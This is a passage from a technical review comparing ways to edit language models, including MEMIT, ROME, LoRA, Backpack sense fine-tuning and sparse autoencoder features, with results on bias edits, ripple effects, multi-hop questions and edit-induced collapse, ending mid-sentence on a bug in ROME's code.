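The test texts are much harder than the training sentences. For each country, GPT-4 wrote about five paragraphs that mention the country and lead up to naming its capital. They average about 110 tokens, compared with ten for the training sentence. The test sentences for verbs put other words between subject and verb, as in "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries". Later work supports testing on natural text. On QAEdit, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*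 (2026), edits that worked on their own prompts did worse on natural questions.

The score for hard negatives is the rise in the model's loss on the correct continuation. This score has no pass mark or cap, so the methods have equal limits only for damage to general text. An editing method can stay within that limit and still do a lot of harm close to the edit, because a few hundred sentences about researchers or Romania barely affect the average over ordinary web pages.

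They chose each method's settings on one group of training and test examples, then trained the original model again with those settings on a separate group. The reported success rates are averages over ten runs. This procedure matters because every method was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### MEMIT with and without the entity marked

The first contest used Pythia, a family of ordinary transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the MLP matrices and with MEMIT. Both kinds of fine-tuning included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on general text:

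total loss = loss on the examples + λ × KL(edited model, original model)

At the middle cap, LoRA did best on average at most model sizes and full fine-tuning did worst. None of the three methods helped much with stereotypes or recent subjects.

For the non-factual tasks, the researchers changed the objective of MEMIT's search for a target vector. In the gender task, the search adjusts the vector until "he" and "she" are equally likely. They also ran two versions of MEMIT. The plain-text version received the same strings as the other methods and treated the whole opening, "The capital of Romania is", as the subject. In the other, they marked "Romania" as the subject, as MEMIT normally requires.

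Marking the entity made MEMIT much more effective. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model at the middle cap, plain-text MEMIT raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points on capitals, 1.7 on chief executives and 7.3 on gender. With the entity marked, the gains were 21.0, 21.8 and 32.2 points. A likely reason is that the two versions take MEMIT's key from different tokens. The plain-text version takes it from "is", at the end of a phrase that seldom occurs in a test paragraph, while the marked version takes it from the entity's name, such as "Romania", which occurs in every paragraph about Romania.

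The gender result surprised the researchers, because MEMIT was designed for facts. But the test covered only the 20 professions that had training examples, so each profession had its own edit. Marking the entity made little difference for stereotypes (a gain of 0.8 points) or rare verbs (a loss of 0.2).

MEMIT also did the least harm on hard negatives, and usually lowered the loss on them slightly. LoRA damaged the models' ability to repeat a pronoun already given in the text. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues conclude that LoRA generalises somewhat too much and MEMIT too little. MEMIT may not generalise too little when the entity is marked, because that version changed the models' behaviour far more.

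The set-up probably understates what MEMIT can do on Pythia, because the researchers tried only the layers chosen by causal tracing, while they searched many ranges of layers for LoRA. The results may also not carry over to other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through their early attention layers, and recommends that edits to those models target attention more than the MLPs that MEMIT changes.

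### Fine-tuning a few sense vectors

The second comparison used the original 170-million-parameter Backpack. Its developers had found and edited a gendered sense by hand. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues automated both steps in a method they call sense fine-tuning.

The method scores every sense vector c for each training example:

importance(c) = weight on c in predicting the example's continuations − λ × average weight on c in general text

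The weights are the Backpack's α values, added up over the tokens of the continuation. If an example has two continuations, such as "he" and "she", the weights for both count. λ was usually 1,000, a heavy penalty for senses the model uses everywhere.

In the example "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the tokenizer splits off "aur" as one piece of "Nauru" and splits "Yaren" into "Y" and "aren". If one sense of "aur" has a weight of 0.3 when the model predicts "Y" and 0.2 when it predicts "aren", and its total weight in general text averages 0.0001, then its importance is 0.5 − 1000 × 0.0001 = 0.4. A sense of "the" might have a higher total weight in the example, say 0.6, but average 0.01 in general text, so its importance would be 0.6 − 1000 × 0.01 = −9.4. The method would therefore choose the sense of "aur".

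Sense finetuning trains only the 5 to 12 highest-scoring senses for each example, out of about 804,000 in the model. The transformer that computes the weights on the senses stays frozen. Each chosen sense gets its own adjustment, because changing the network that produces all the senses would alter those of unrelated words.

Because the logits are linear in the sense vectors, the training step has a simple form. Let E(w) be the embedding of word w, and let h be the weighted sum of sense vectors. The logit of w is E(w)·h, so

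log p(y) = E(y)·h − log(sum over w of exp(E(w)·h))

Differentiating with respect to h gives E(y) minus the average embedding of all words, each weighted by its current probability. A sense c enters h multiplied by its weight α, so for one target token, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues obtain

change in c = learning rate × α × (E(y) − average predicted embedding)

Each step pulls the sense towards the embedding of the word that should come next and away from what the model predicts now.

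Suppose a vocabulary has two words, the right one with embedding (2, 0) and the wrong one with embedding (0, 2), and the model gives the right word a probability of 10%. The average embedding, weighted by probability, is (0.2, 1.8), and subtracting it from the right word's embedding gives (1.8, −1.8). With an α of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the sense moves by (0.9, −0.9), which raises its score for the right word by 1.8 and lowers its score for the wrong word by the same amount. When the right word's probability reaches 90%, the difference shrinks to (0.2, −0.2) and the sense nearly stops moving.

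For a stereotype, the sign is reversed, so the sense moves away from the stereotyped word. For pronouns, the average embedding cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. If "he" is too likely, the sense moves in the direction E(she) − E(he), which is close to what an editor balancing the pronouns by hand would do.

The table shows the change in success rate on the Backpack, in percentage points. The last column is for the loosest cap and the three before it are for the strictest.

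| Task | Success before editing | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning | Sense fine-tuning, loosest cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| Chief executives | 3.1% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Gender | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Rare verbs | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Recent subjects | 23.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
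| Average | 29.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

Gender and rare verbs account for nearly four fifths of the 4.8-point average. On capitals, sense fine-tuning gained only slightly more than full fine-tuning at the strictest cap, 2.6 points against 2.0 with a standard error of 0.4. At the loosest cap, full fine-tuning gained 5.3 points on chief executives and 16.7 on rare verbs, slightly more than sense fine-tuning did.

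The edited Backpack still failed on most of the test texts for facts and gender. At the strictest cap on damage, it passed about 12.5% of the paragraphs on capitals, 4.7% of those on chief executives and 21% of the gender texts.

Sense fine-tuning did more harm than the other methods on hard negatives at the two looser caps. At the loosest, it raised the loss on dictionary definitions of the stereotyped groups from 51.9 to 59.1, while LoRA raised it by 2.1 and full fine-tuning by 0.1. It also raised the loss on sentences with the rare verbs by 5.4. At the middle cap the two rises were 0.5 and 1.9, and at the strictest they almost disappeared. Such spillover is likely because an edited sense favours the same words in every context. The gender edits caused no measurable harm, possibly because the model can still copy a pronoun that appears earlier in the text.

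### Lending a Backpack's edit to GPT-J

Few people would replace a large model with a 170-million-parameter one because it is easier to edit. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues therefore transferred the Backpack's edit to the much larger GPT-J, which has no sense vectors. They ran GPT-J unchanged and added the difference that the edit had made to the small model:

log p(new) = log p(GPT-J) + β × (log p(edited Backpack) − log p(original Backpack)), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one

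β was set as close to 1 as the cap allowed. The two models split text into the same tokens, so their scores can be added directly. This takes little extra computation because sense fine-tuning leaves the weights α unchanged, so the system computes them once and repeats only the final sum for the edited version.

Suppose the edit raises the Backpack's log-probability for the right city by 1.2 and leaves other words unchanged, and that β is 1. If GPT-J originally gave the city a probability of 10%, that rises to about 27%, which passes the 20% mark. If GPT-J originally gave it 0.1%, that rises to only about 0.3%. The small model's correction therefore helps most where the large model was already close to the answer.

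The average gains, in percentage points over the six data sets, show how much the result depends on the cap.

| Permitted rise in loss | Backpack, full fine-tuning | Backpack, LoRA | Backpack, sense fine-tuning | GPT-J, full fine-tuning | GPT-J, LoRA | GPT-J with the Backpack's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
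| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

At the strictest cap, adding the small model's edit to GPT-J improved it more than editing GPT-J itself did, without measurable harm on hard negatives. At the looser caps, the small model's edit helped less than editing GPT-J directly and raised the loss on hard negatives, by an average of 2.29 at the loosest cap. LoRA on GPT-J was much better at the factual tasks when the cap was loose enough. At the middle cap, it gained 11.1 points on capitals and 16.6 on chief executives, while the small model's edit gained 6.4 and 1.0. The small model's edit did better on rare verbs (18.1 against 6.2), gender and stereotypes.

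Hewitt, Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak model's architecture may make it a better target for editing, and that developers could design one model for ability and another for editability. The results at the strictest cap support the idea for word choice and grammar. For facts at that cap, the Backpack's edit clearly beat LoRA only on chief executives. The two were close on capitals (4.2 and 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1 for LoRA).

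### What the contest leaves open

The researchers never ran MEMIT on the Backpack. They list it among the methods they meant to compare there but report no score for it. The closest comparison is between different models under the same middle cap on damage.

| Task | MEMIT, entity marked, Pythia 6.9B | LoRA, GPT-J | Sense fine-tuning, Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.0 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Chief executives | 21.8 | 16.6 | 0.6 |
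| Gender | 32.2 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Stereotypes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Rare verbs | −0.2 | 6.2 | 15.1 |

When the entity was marked, MEMIT gained far more than sense fine-tuning did on both factual tasks and on gender. An editor who can write "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" can usually also mark Romania as the entity, so the marked version is the fairer one for facts. Sense fine-tuning needs no mark, and it did better on stereotypes and rare verbs, where MEMIT had almost no effect. But the models are too different for the table to rank the methods. A larger model may already be close to passing on many texts, so that a small change is enough. Before any edit, GPT-J passed 42.8% of the paragraphs on capitals, more than twice the rate the Backpack reached after sense fine-tuning at the loosest cap.

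The poor LoRA results on the Backpack are also weak evidence about LoRA elsewhere. At the middle cap, LoRA gained an average of 6.1 points on GPT-J and 0.6 on the Backpack. One possible cause is that the researchers applied LoRA to the transformer's MLPs, and a Backpack's transformer only decides how much weight each sense gets. Retraining it could make the model rely more on existing senses but could not teach any of them a new word. That can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning can also change the senses and did hardly better. The researchers also tried 25 settings for each method on the Backpack but 10 for each fine-tuning method on GPT-J. This difference may matter most at the strictest cap, where many settings fail.

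The study doesn't include activation steering. An operator could apply the same cap by raising the steering strength until general loss reached the limit, but typical strengths would have to be much lower. The truthfulness intervention of Li and colleagues raised Vicuna's loss on web text by about 28%, hundreds of times what the loosest cap allows. The study also leaves out prompting. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues accept that putting the examples in the prompt might help, but they chose to improve the model itself because context space is limited.

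The 2023 Backpack study also trained a 124-million-parameter transformer that would have been a closer match, since it was trained on the same text as the Backpack and had almost the same perplexity. Running MEMIT with marked entities on that model, under the same caps, would have separated the effect of the architecture from the effects of size and training data.

No later study appears to have compared built-in and located edits on matched models. Skianis and colleagues measured the side effects of debiasing, but only compared one kind of Backpack with another. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering directions into weight edits and compares the result with AlphaEdit and inference-time intervention, both methods for already trained models.

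Cruz and Aji come nearest to a comparison at equal damage, because they tested two kinds of edit on the same base model, SmolLM2-360M. One boosted a sense in the pathway they had added beside the frozen model. The other changed a single coordinate of the model's ordinary internal vector, with the size of the change limited to match the sense edit. The search for the best sense or coordinate could use substitutes that human annotators had suggested. The coordinate edit raised the log-probability of those substitutes 6.2 times as much as the sense edit did, but it moved the model's overall predictions about 31 times as far, measured by KL divergence.

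Cruz and Aji take this as evidence that senses allow more precise edits. But the coordinate edit was 6.2 times as strong, and for changes this small, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Matching that strength would therefore multiply the sense edit's KL divergence by about 38, slightly more than the factor of 31 they measured for the coordinate edit. On these averages, the added senses are no more precise than an ordinary coordinate when both edits have the same effect.

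## Does knowing where a behaviour sits make the edit better?

People who build edit points into a model and people who search for them in a finished one both assume that knowing where a behaviour sits helps them change it more effectively. Cruz and Aji's finding that an ordinary coordinate was about as precise as a purpose-built sense is one reason to test this assumption. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts which layer is best to edit in dense transformers.

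### Causal tracing and edit success

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly and traced the MLPs separately for each fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had averaged their traces over many facts before choosing layers. The results varied widely from fact to fact. ROME and MEMIT edits succeed in layers 4 to 9, but many facts seemed to be stored elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing places near layer 6.

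For each fact and layer, the researchers compared two fractions:

edit success = (rise in the probability of the new answer) / (largest rise possible)

tracing effect = (probability regained by restoring clean states) / (probability lost to noise)

In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt about the Space Needle, and 0.001 once noise garbles the name. If restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers brought the probability back to 0.47, the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability recovered, would be about 0.51.

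At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. This accounts for less than 2% of the variation in edit success, and the sign is the opposite of the expected one. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over the nine layers that Hase and colleagues edited, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

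Part of the pattern arises because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of what the choice of layer explains. But tracing also failed where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues ran four editing methods, including fine-tuning, on five versions of the editing task. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for paraphrases, neighbouring subjects, zsRE and GPT-2 XL.

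The five tasks included erasing a fact and strengthening one already stored in the model, where knowing the fact's location ought to help. Tracing was most useful in Fact Forcing, but added only about 3 points even there. That task trains the model to give the true answer when noise garbles the subject, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same running total. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Causal tracing shows where the information passes through the model, but an editor needs to know where a change works best. They still credit tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject's name. They tested short English prompts on two models of at most six billion parameters.

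### Looking up a fact and reading it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirmed these doubts about causal tracing but found that another way of locating facts did help. Much as Meng and colleagues had proposed, the paper divides recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add properties such as an athlete's sport to the vectors for the name. In the extraction stage, later components turn the property into an answer.

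Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing, which score a component by its effect on the output, tend to select components in the extraction stage. An edit there can change the answer in one format while leaving the original fact in the model, where a prompt in another format can still retrieve it.

The lookup stage for 1,567 athletes in three sports was located by training probes to read each athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors and choosing the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. Probing this way requires a short list of possible answers. For CounterFact, the search started with the components that write the answer directly into the logits, then moved to the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

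"Mechanistic Unlearning" (Guo et al., 2024) compares fine-tuning only the layers that look up facts about a subject with baselines including fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components and the whole model. The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In the main task, the models were trained to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then tested with multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over usefully to this format, beating the other methods by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact, with slightly fewer side effects on neighbouring facts.

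The researchers also tried to recover the old facts by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

The relearning result comes from that one sports task, with 8 or 32 athletes in each test half. The CounterFact edits were too hard to reverse with any method, so they did not show a difference between the methods. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every player of one game, most ways of choosing components worked about equally well. Every edit in the comparison was a form of fine-tuning, so the results don't show that ROME or MEMIT would improve if applied to the lookup layers.

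Even so, the study partly answers Hase and colleagues' challenge. Where an edit is made can greatly affect how well it lasts, and a method that finds the places with the largest effect on the output may miss the right one. Work from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning relied on a search by trial edits, and the success of Davarmanesh and colleagues' steering depended heavily on which token they read.

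### What a built-in part guarantees

The designers of editable models hope to avoid this search. Madsen and colleagues set out conditions that help to separate what such a design ensures from what its designers only intend. Some concern the effect of an edit: the model must use the part to make its prediction, the change calculated in advance must match the actual change, and the model's training must have included edits of that kind. Others concern meaning: the label must describe what the part contains, and the parts together must account for enough of the prediction.

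Backpacks and Steerling's concept module are additive, so the calculated change in the logits from an edit is exact. This does not guarantee that a part's label is correct or that a single part contains the whole behaviour.

Removing the gendered sense from the Backpack changed each prediction exactly as calculated, but the gender bias ratio stayed above 2 even after Hewitt and colleagues fitted how much of the sense to remove for each profession. The remaining bias must come from what is left of that sense, from other senses and from other words, and their contributions vary from sentence to sentence.

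Suppose that in one sentence the gendered sense of "nurse" adds 1.6 to the log-odds of "she" over "he", while everything else adds 0.6 in favour of "he". The model then favours "she" by 1.0, or 2.7 to 1. Removing the sense leaves "he" ahead by 0.6, or 1.8 to 1, while removing five eighths of it balances the pronouns. If everything else adds only 0.2 in favour of "he" in another sentence, the same five-eighths edit leaves "she" ahead by 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Although the effect of the edit can be calculated exactly in both sentences, no single change to this sense balances both.

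Editing a Backpack still involves locating, because the editor has to find the right sense. Hewitt and colleagues found theirs by inspection, but in the Chinese Backpack the most obvious sense was the wrong one for most of the words. Hewitt and colleagues write that the usefulness of the guarantee depends on how well the senses have specialised for the kind of control someone wants.

In Steerling, an editor can look a concept up by name and change its activation in the concept module. The effect on the logits is exact but limited, because activations lie between 0 and 1. If a concept gives "lease" a score of 5 and its activation is already 0.8, raising the activation to 1 adds only 1 to the logit. To add more, the editor has to set the activation outside the range in which the model was trained. The effect is also exact only within a single pass, and Steerling fills each block of text over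 many passes. Once an edit changes some of the words, the activations in later passes change too.

Steerling's standard steering method has a stronger effect but does not give the exact result, because it adds the concept's direction in earlier layers, as activation steering does in a dense transformer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but argue that their direction is better because it is a parameter the model already uses, not an estimate.

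That argument is strongest at the output, where the model uses the embedding. The architecture does not make the same direction represent the same concept in earlier layers. Injected concepts often failed until Madsen and colleagues trained the model on them, which fits their condition that a model must have been trained on such edits. The extra training did not provide a formula for predicting the outcome.

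### A name that covers too little

Leakage can spoil an edit even when its effect on the logits is exact. Suppose a unit named "sports" has an activation of 0.9, and its embedding gives "match" a score of 3, "he" a score of 0.8 and "she" a score of zero. Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit of "match" by 2.7, as the editor expects, but it also lowers the logit of "he" by 0.72, which roughly halves the odds of "he" against "she".

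Before making an edit, an editor can check whether a unit's embedding leaks information about gender by calculating the unit's score for every word in the vocabulary. A dense transformer has no such table for its facts or biases. Leakage in the activation is harder to see. If the unit's activation is 0.9 in reports on men's football and 0.6 in reports on women's, it carries information about gender even when the embedding gives the pronouns equal scores.

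Madsen and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels fit lists of words associated with each concept. The pipeline's labels scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This shows that the concepts make sense to readers. But the pipeline made those labels before the model existed, so the study can't show that the unit trained for "sports" contains only sport.

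### Features that change with the random seed

The features of a sparse autoencoder are the nearest thing to a list of named units in a dense transformer, but critics object that the list depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On one MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. On an MLP of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, autoencoders with four times as many features shared 30%.

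Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so an editor could find a convincing feature for tenant law in one autoencoder and no similar feature in another. Overlap fell as the number of features in each autoencoder grew, and it was higher with longer training and with an older type of autoencoder.

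Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. With a shorter list of features and a looser rule for counting a match, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features turned up in nearly every run or in almost none.

Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the directions that matter most for prediction seem largely reproducible. The unstable features together covered much the same region of the space of internal vectors in each run, but each run divided that region differently. Someone editing a concept in that region therefore has less reason to treat one feature's direction as the place where the model stores it.

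A different check replaces learned directions with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with restricted versions on RAVEL, a test of targeted edits. A good edit on RAVEL might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on a layer of Gemma 2 2B:

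| Version | What stays random | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each feature's direction stays within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start | About 0.73, up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Each feature's direction | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern that activates each feature | 0.63 |

Only the soft-frozen autoencoders in this work matched trained ones on causal editing, and they are not wholly random. Each direction must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its start, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. The fully frozen versions scored at least about 0.1 lower. Madsen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite this work as showing that random autoencoders match trained ones.

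The random baselines still score surprisingly high. This may be because RAVEL trains a mask on examples to choose which features to swap, so it can search tens of thousands of features for a useful combination even when none has a clear meaning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders. ROME and contrastive steering vectors use no autoencoder, so neither the seed results nor the random baselines are evidence against them.

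Steerling has some protection because its list of concept names is fixed in advance, so, as Madsen and colleagues point out, training runs with different parameters would still share the same concept library. But two runs could learn different contents for the same name, and Steerling's unknown concepts have no names to keep them consistent between runs. Hewitt and colleagues call it incidental that the gender stereotype in the Backpack ended up in sense 10 rather than another sense.

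### Observations that would favour a built-in address

A fair test would compare an editable model with a dense transformer trained on the same text to about the same perplexity. In the editable model, the editor would choose a unit by its name or its list of promoted words before seeing any results. In the dense transformer, the editor could use the best available search, including trial edits, and would record how many examples and attempts it took. The two edits would be matched for strength and for damage to general text. Having a built-in location for the behaviour would be an advantage if the editable model's edit carried over better to paraphrases and multiple-choice questions and did less harm on hard negatives, or if the results were equal but the dense transformer needed many more trials.

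The named unit needs a separate check, because an editable model might be easier to edit everywhere, as GPT-J was with ROME. Editing that unit should work better than editing randomly chosen units in the same model, and better than editing a direction fitted afterwards from examples. Researchers could also use Hase and colleagues' method. For each behaviour, they would measure how much of the prediction comes from the unit, then test whether that share predicts how much editing the unit changes whole generated passages. A correlation near zero would mean that the name is no better a guide to where to edit than causal tracing was.

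Leakage and chance should be measured directly. Suppressing "sports" should remove sports vocabulary without changing the balance of pronouns, and the result should hold in a second model trained from a different seed. Relearning would show whether the unit held the behaviour or only one route to it. If a researcher suppresses a concept, briefly retrains the model on half of the related material and finds that the model recovers the other half too, the unknown concepts or the residual probably still contained a copy.

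## Do factual edits hold up?

A researcher can test how far a factual edit reached by asking the edited model about something that follows from the new fact, which is more direct than retraining the model on half of the old material. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model's answers should also make Prince that person's sibling, while his mother stays the same.

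### Implied facts

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 2,000 facts that had only recently entered the database, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about subjects with much-visited Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, of six kinds:

| Kind of question | What should hold after Prince gains a sibling |
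|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new sibling has Prince as a sibling |
| Combination with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new sibling's |
| Combination with facts about another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include the new one |
| Subject aliases | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
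| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

The evaluation included only edits after which the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Low scores therefore can't come from failed edits or gaps in the model's knowledge.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject (86.8% or better). On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and just under 38% on each of the two kinds of combination. It scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, which covers facts the edit should have left unchanged. One possible reason is that ROME's key belongs to the subject, so the edited layer returns the altered value for the Eiffel Tower whether the question concerns the tower's city or its architect.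 The usual locality tests use questions about other subjects, so they miss this damage.

Edits scored much worse on logical consequences when the subject was well known. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a model has more facts about a popular subject that need to change.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". Averaged over the three sets, prompting beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7B LLaMA. Prompting also failed more safely on LLaMA, where in a sample of 200 failures the model declined to answer in 71% of cases and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 18%, compared with 45% and 34.5% after ROME edits. Because the benchmark drops failed edits, the two methods were not tested on exactly the same questions.

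### Questions that need several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) links facts into chains of two to four. One chain goes from the United Kingdom to its prime minister to the prime minister's spouse. After an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The researchers used only chains in which GPT-J could already recall every fact, and edited up to four facts in each. They used ChatGPT to write three versions of each question and counted a case as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly.

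| Editor, on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Whole question answered | Whole question, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fair baseline is 40.5%, because the unedited model often failed to connect facts that it knew individually. After MEMIT, the model could state every link in 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of the questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these editing methods hard-code an answer without connecting it to the rest of what the model knows.

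Part of the failure occurs because ROME and MEMIT tie an edit to a key produced by the subject's name. When the edited fact is Sunak's spouse, for example, a question about the British prime minister's spouse doesn't contain Sunak's name, so no token in it would produce that key. Reasoning step by step helps ROME because the model may write the name itself before it needs the fact.

MeLLo, the same researchers' retrieval system, answered 38.9% of the questions with GPT-J, close to the unedited model's 39.5% on the old facts. When the store held the edits for 3,000 chains at once, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2%, compared with 5.4% for MEMIT. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model, MeLLo scored 52.1% with the edits for one chain and 30.9% with those for 3,000.

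### Whole articles

Most tests of factual edits look at the next few words. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) had edited models write whole passages. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park around it. Each prompt listed properties to cover, such as the tower's architect. They trained a smaller model, mainly on GPT-4 ratings, to score 300 pairs of articles from 1 to 7. The scores below are for the 7B Llama 2 Chat model.

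| Method | Article reflects the edit | Article keeps the subject's other facts | The two articles agree | Natural writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| New fact in the prompt | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

ROME and MEMIT inserted the new fact into the article most reliably, but they also lost the most true facts. After one edit, the model credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. Another edit changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, and the article then described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

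The usual short tests would not have predicted this, because their scores had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.05) with how well an article kept other facts or avoided contradicting itself. Some drift is legitimate, since a tower in Rome should have different landmarks nearby. The exact scores also deserve caution, because the human check covered only 12 edits and the raters agreed weakly with one another (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the loss of other facts matches the low relation specificity in RippleEdits, which needs no human judgement.

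### Many edits, and one edit that ruins a model

Most of these results come from models that had received at most a few edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested ROME and MEMIT by writing CounterFact facts into GPT-J one after another. At first nearly every ROME edit worked, but scores on neighbouring subjects declined steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single further edit made it forget nearly all the earlier ones, fail at ordinary language tasks and stop accepting new edits. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits and broke down in this way after about 1,400.

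The researchers then took each edit that had broken the model under ROME and made it first, on a fresh copy. Each broke the model immediately. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The edits that had broken the model under MEMIT did not do so when made first, so the collapse under MEMIT seems to depend on accumulated changes. The researchers suggest that an edited layer drifts away from the neighbouring layers it was trained with, until they can no longer use its output.

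Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found the same problem in models that had received just one edit. After a ROME edit about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, GPT-J could no longer write coherent text. In GPT-2 XL, an edit that changed the maker of a product named Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised perplexity to 6,275 and lowered accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test, to 54.6%. Yet the model passed the locality check, and its fluency score of 612 looked normal. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto failed the locality check but left perplexity at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 70.8%. The usual scores can therefore fail to detect a badly damaged model, and the researchers recommend measuring perplexity on general text after each edit, which takes little compute.

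### A slip in ROME's code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, searched ROME's mathematics for the cause of these huge updates and found none. The fault was in the program. ROME is meant to use one key, k̄, averaged over random openings placed before the prompt. In two places the code used k°, the key for the prompt without an opening:

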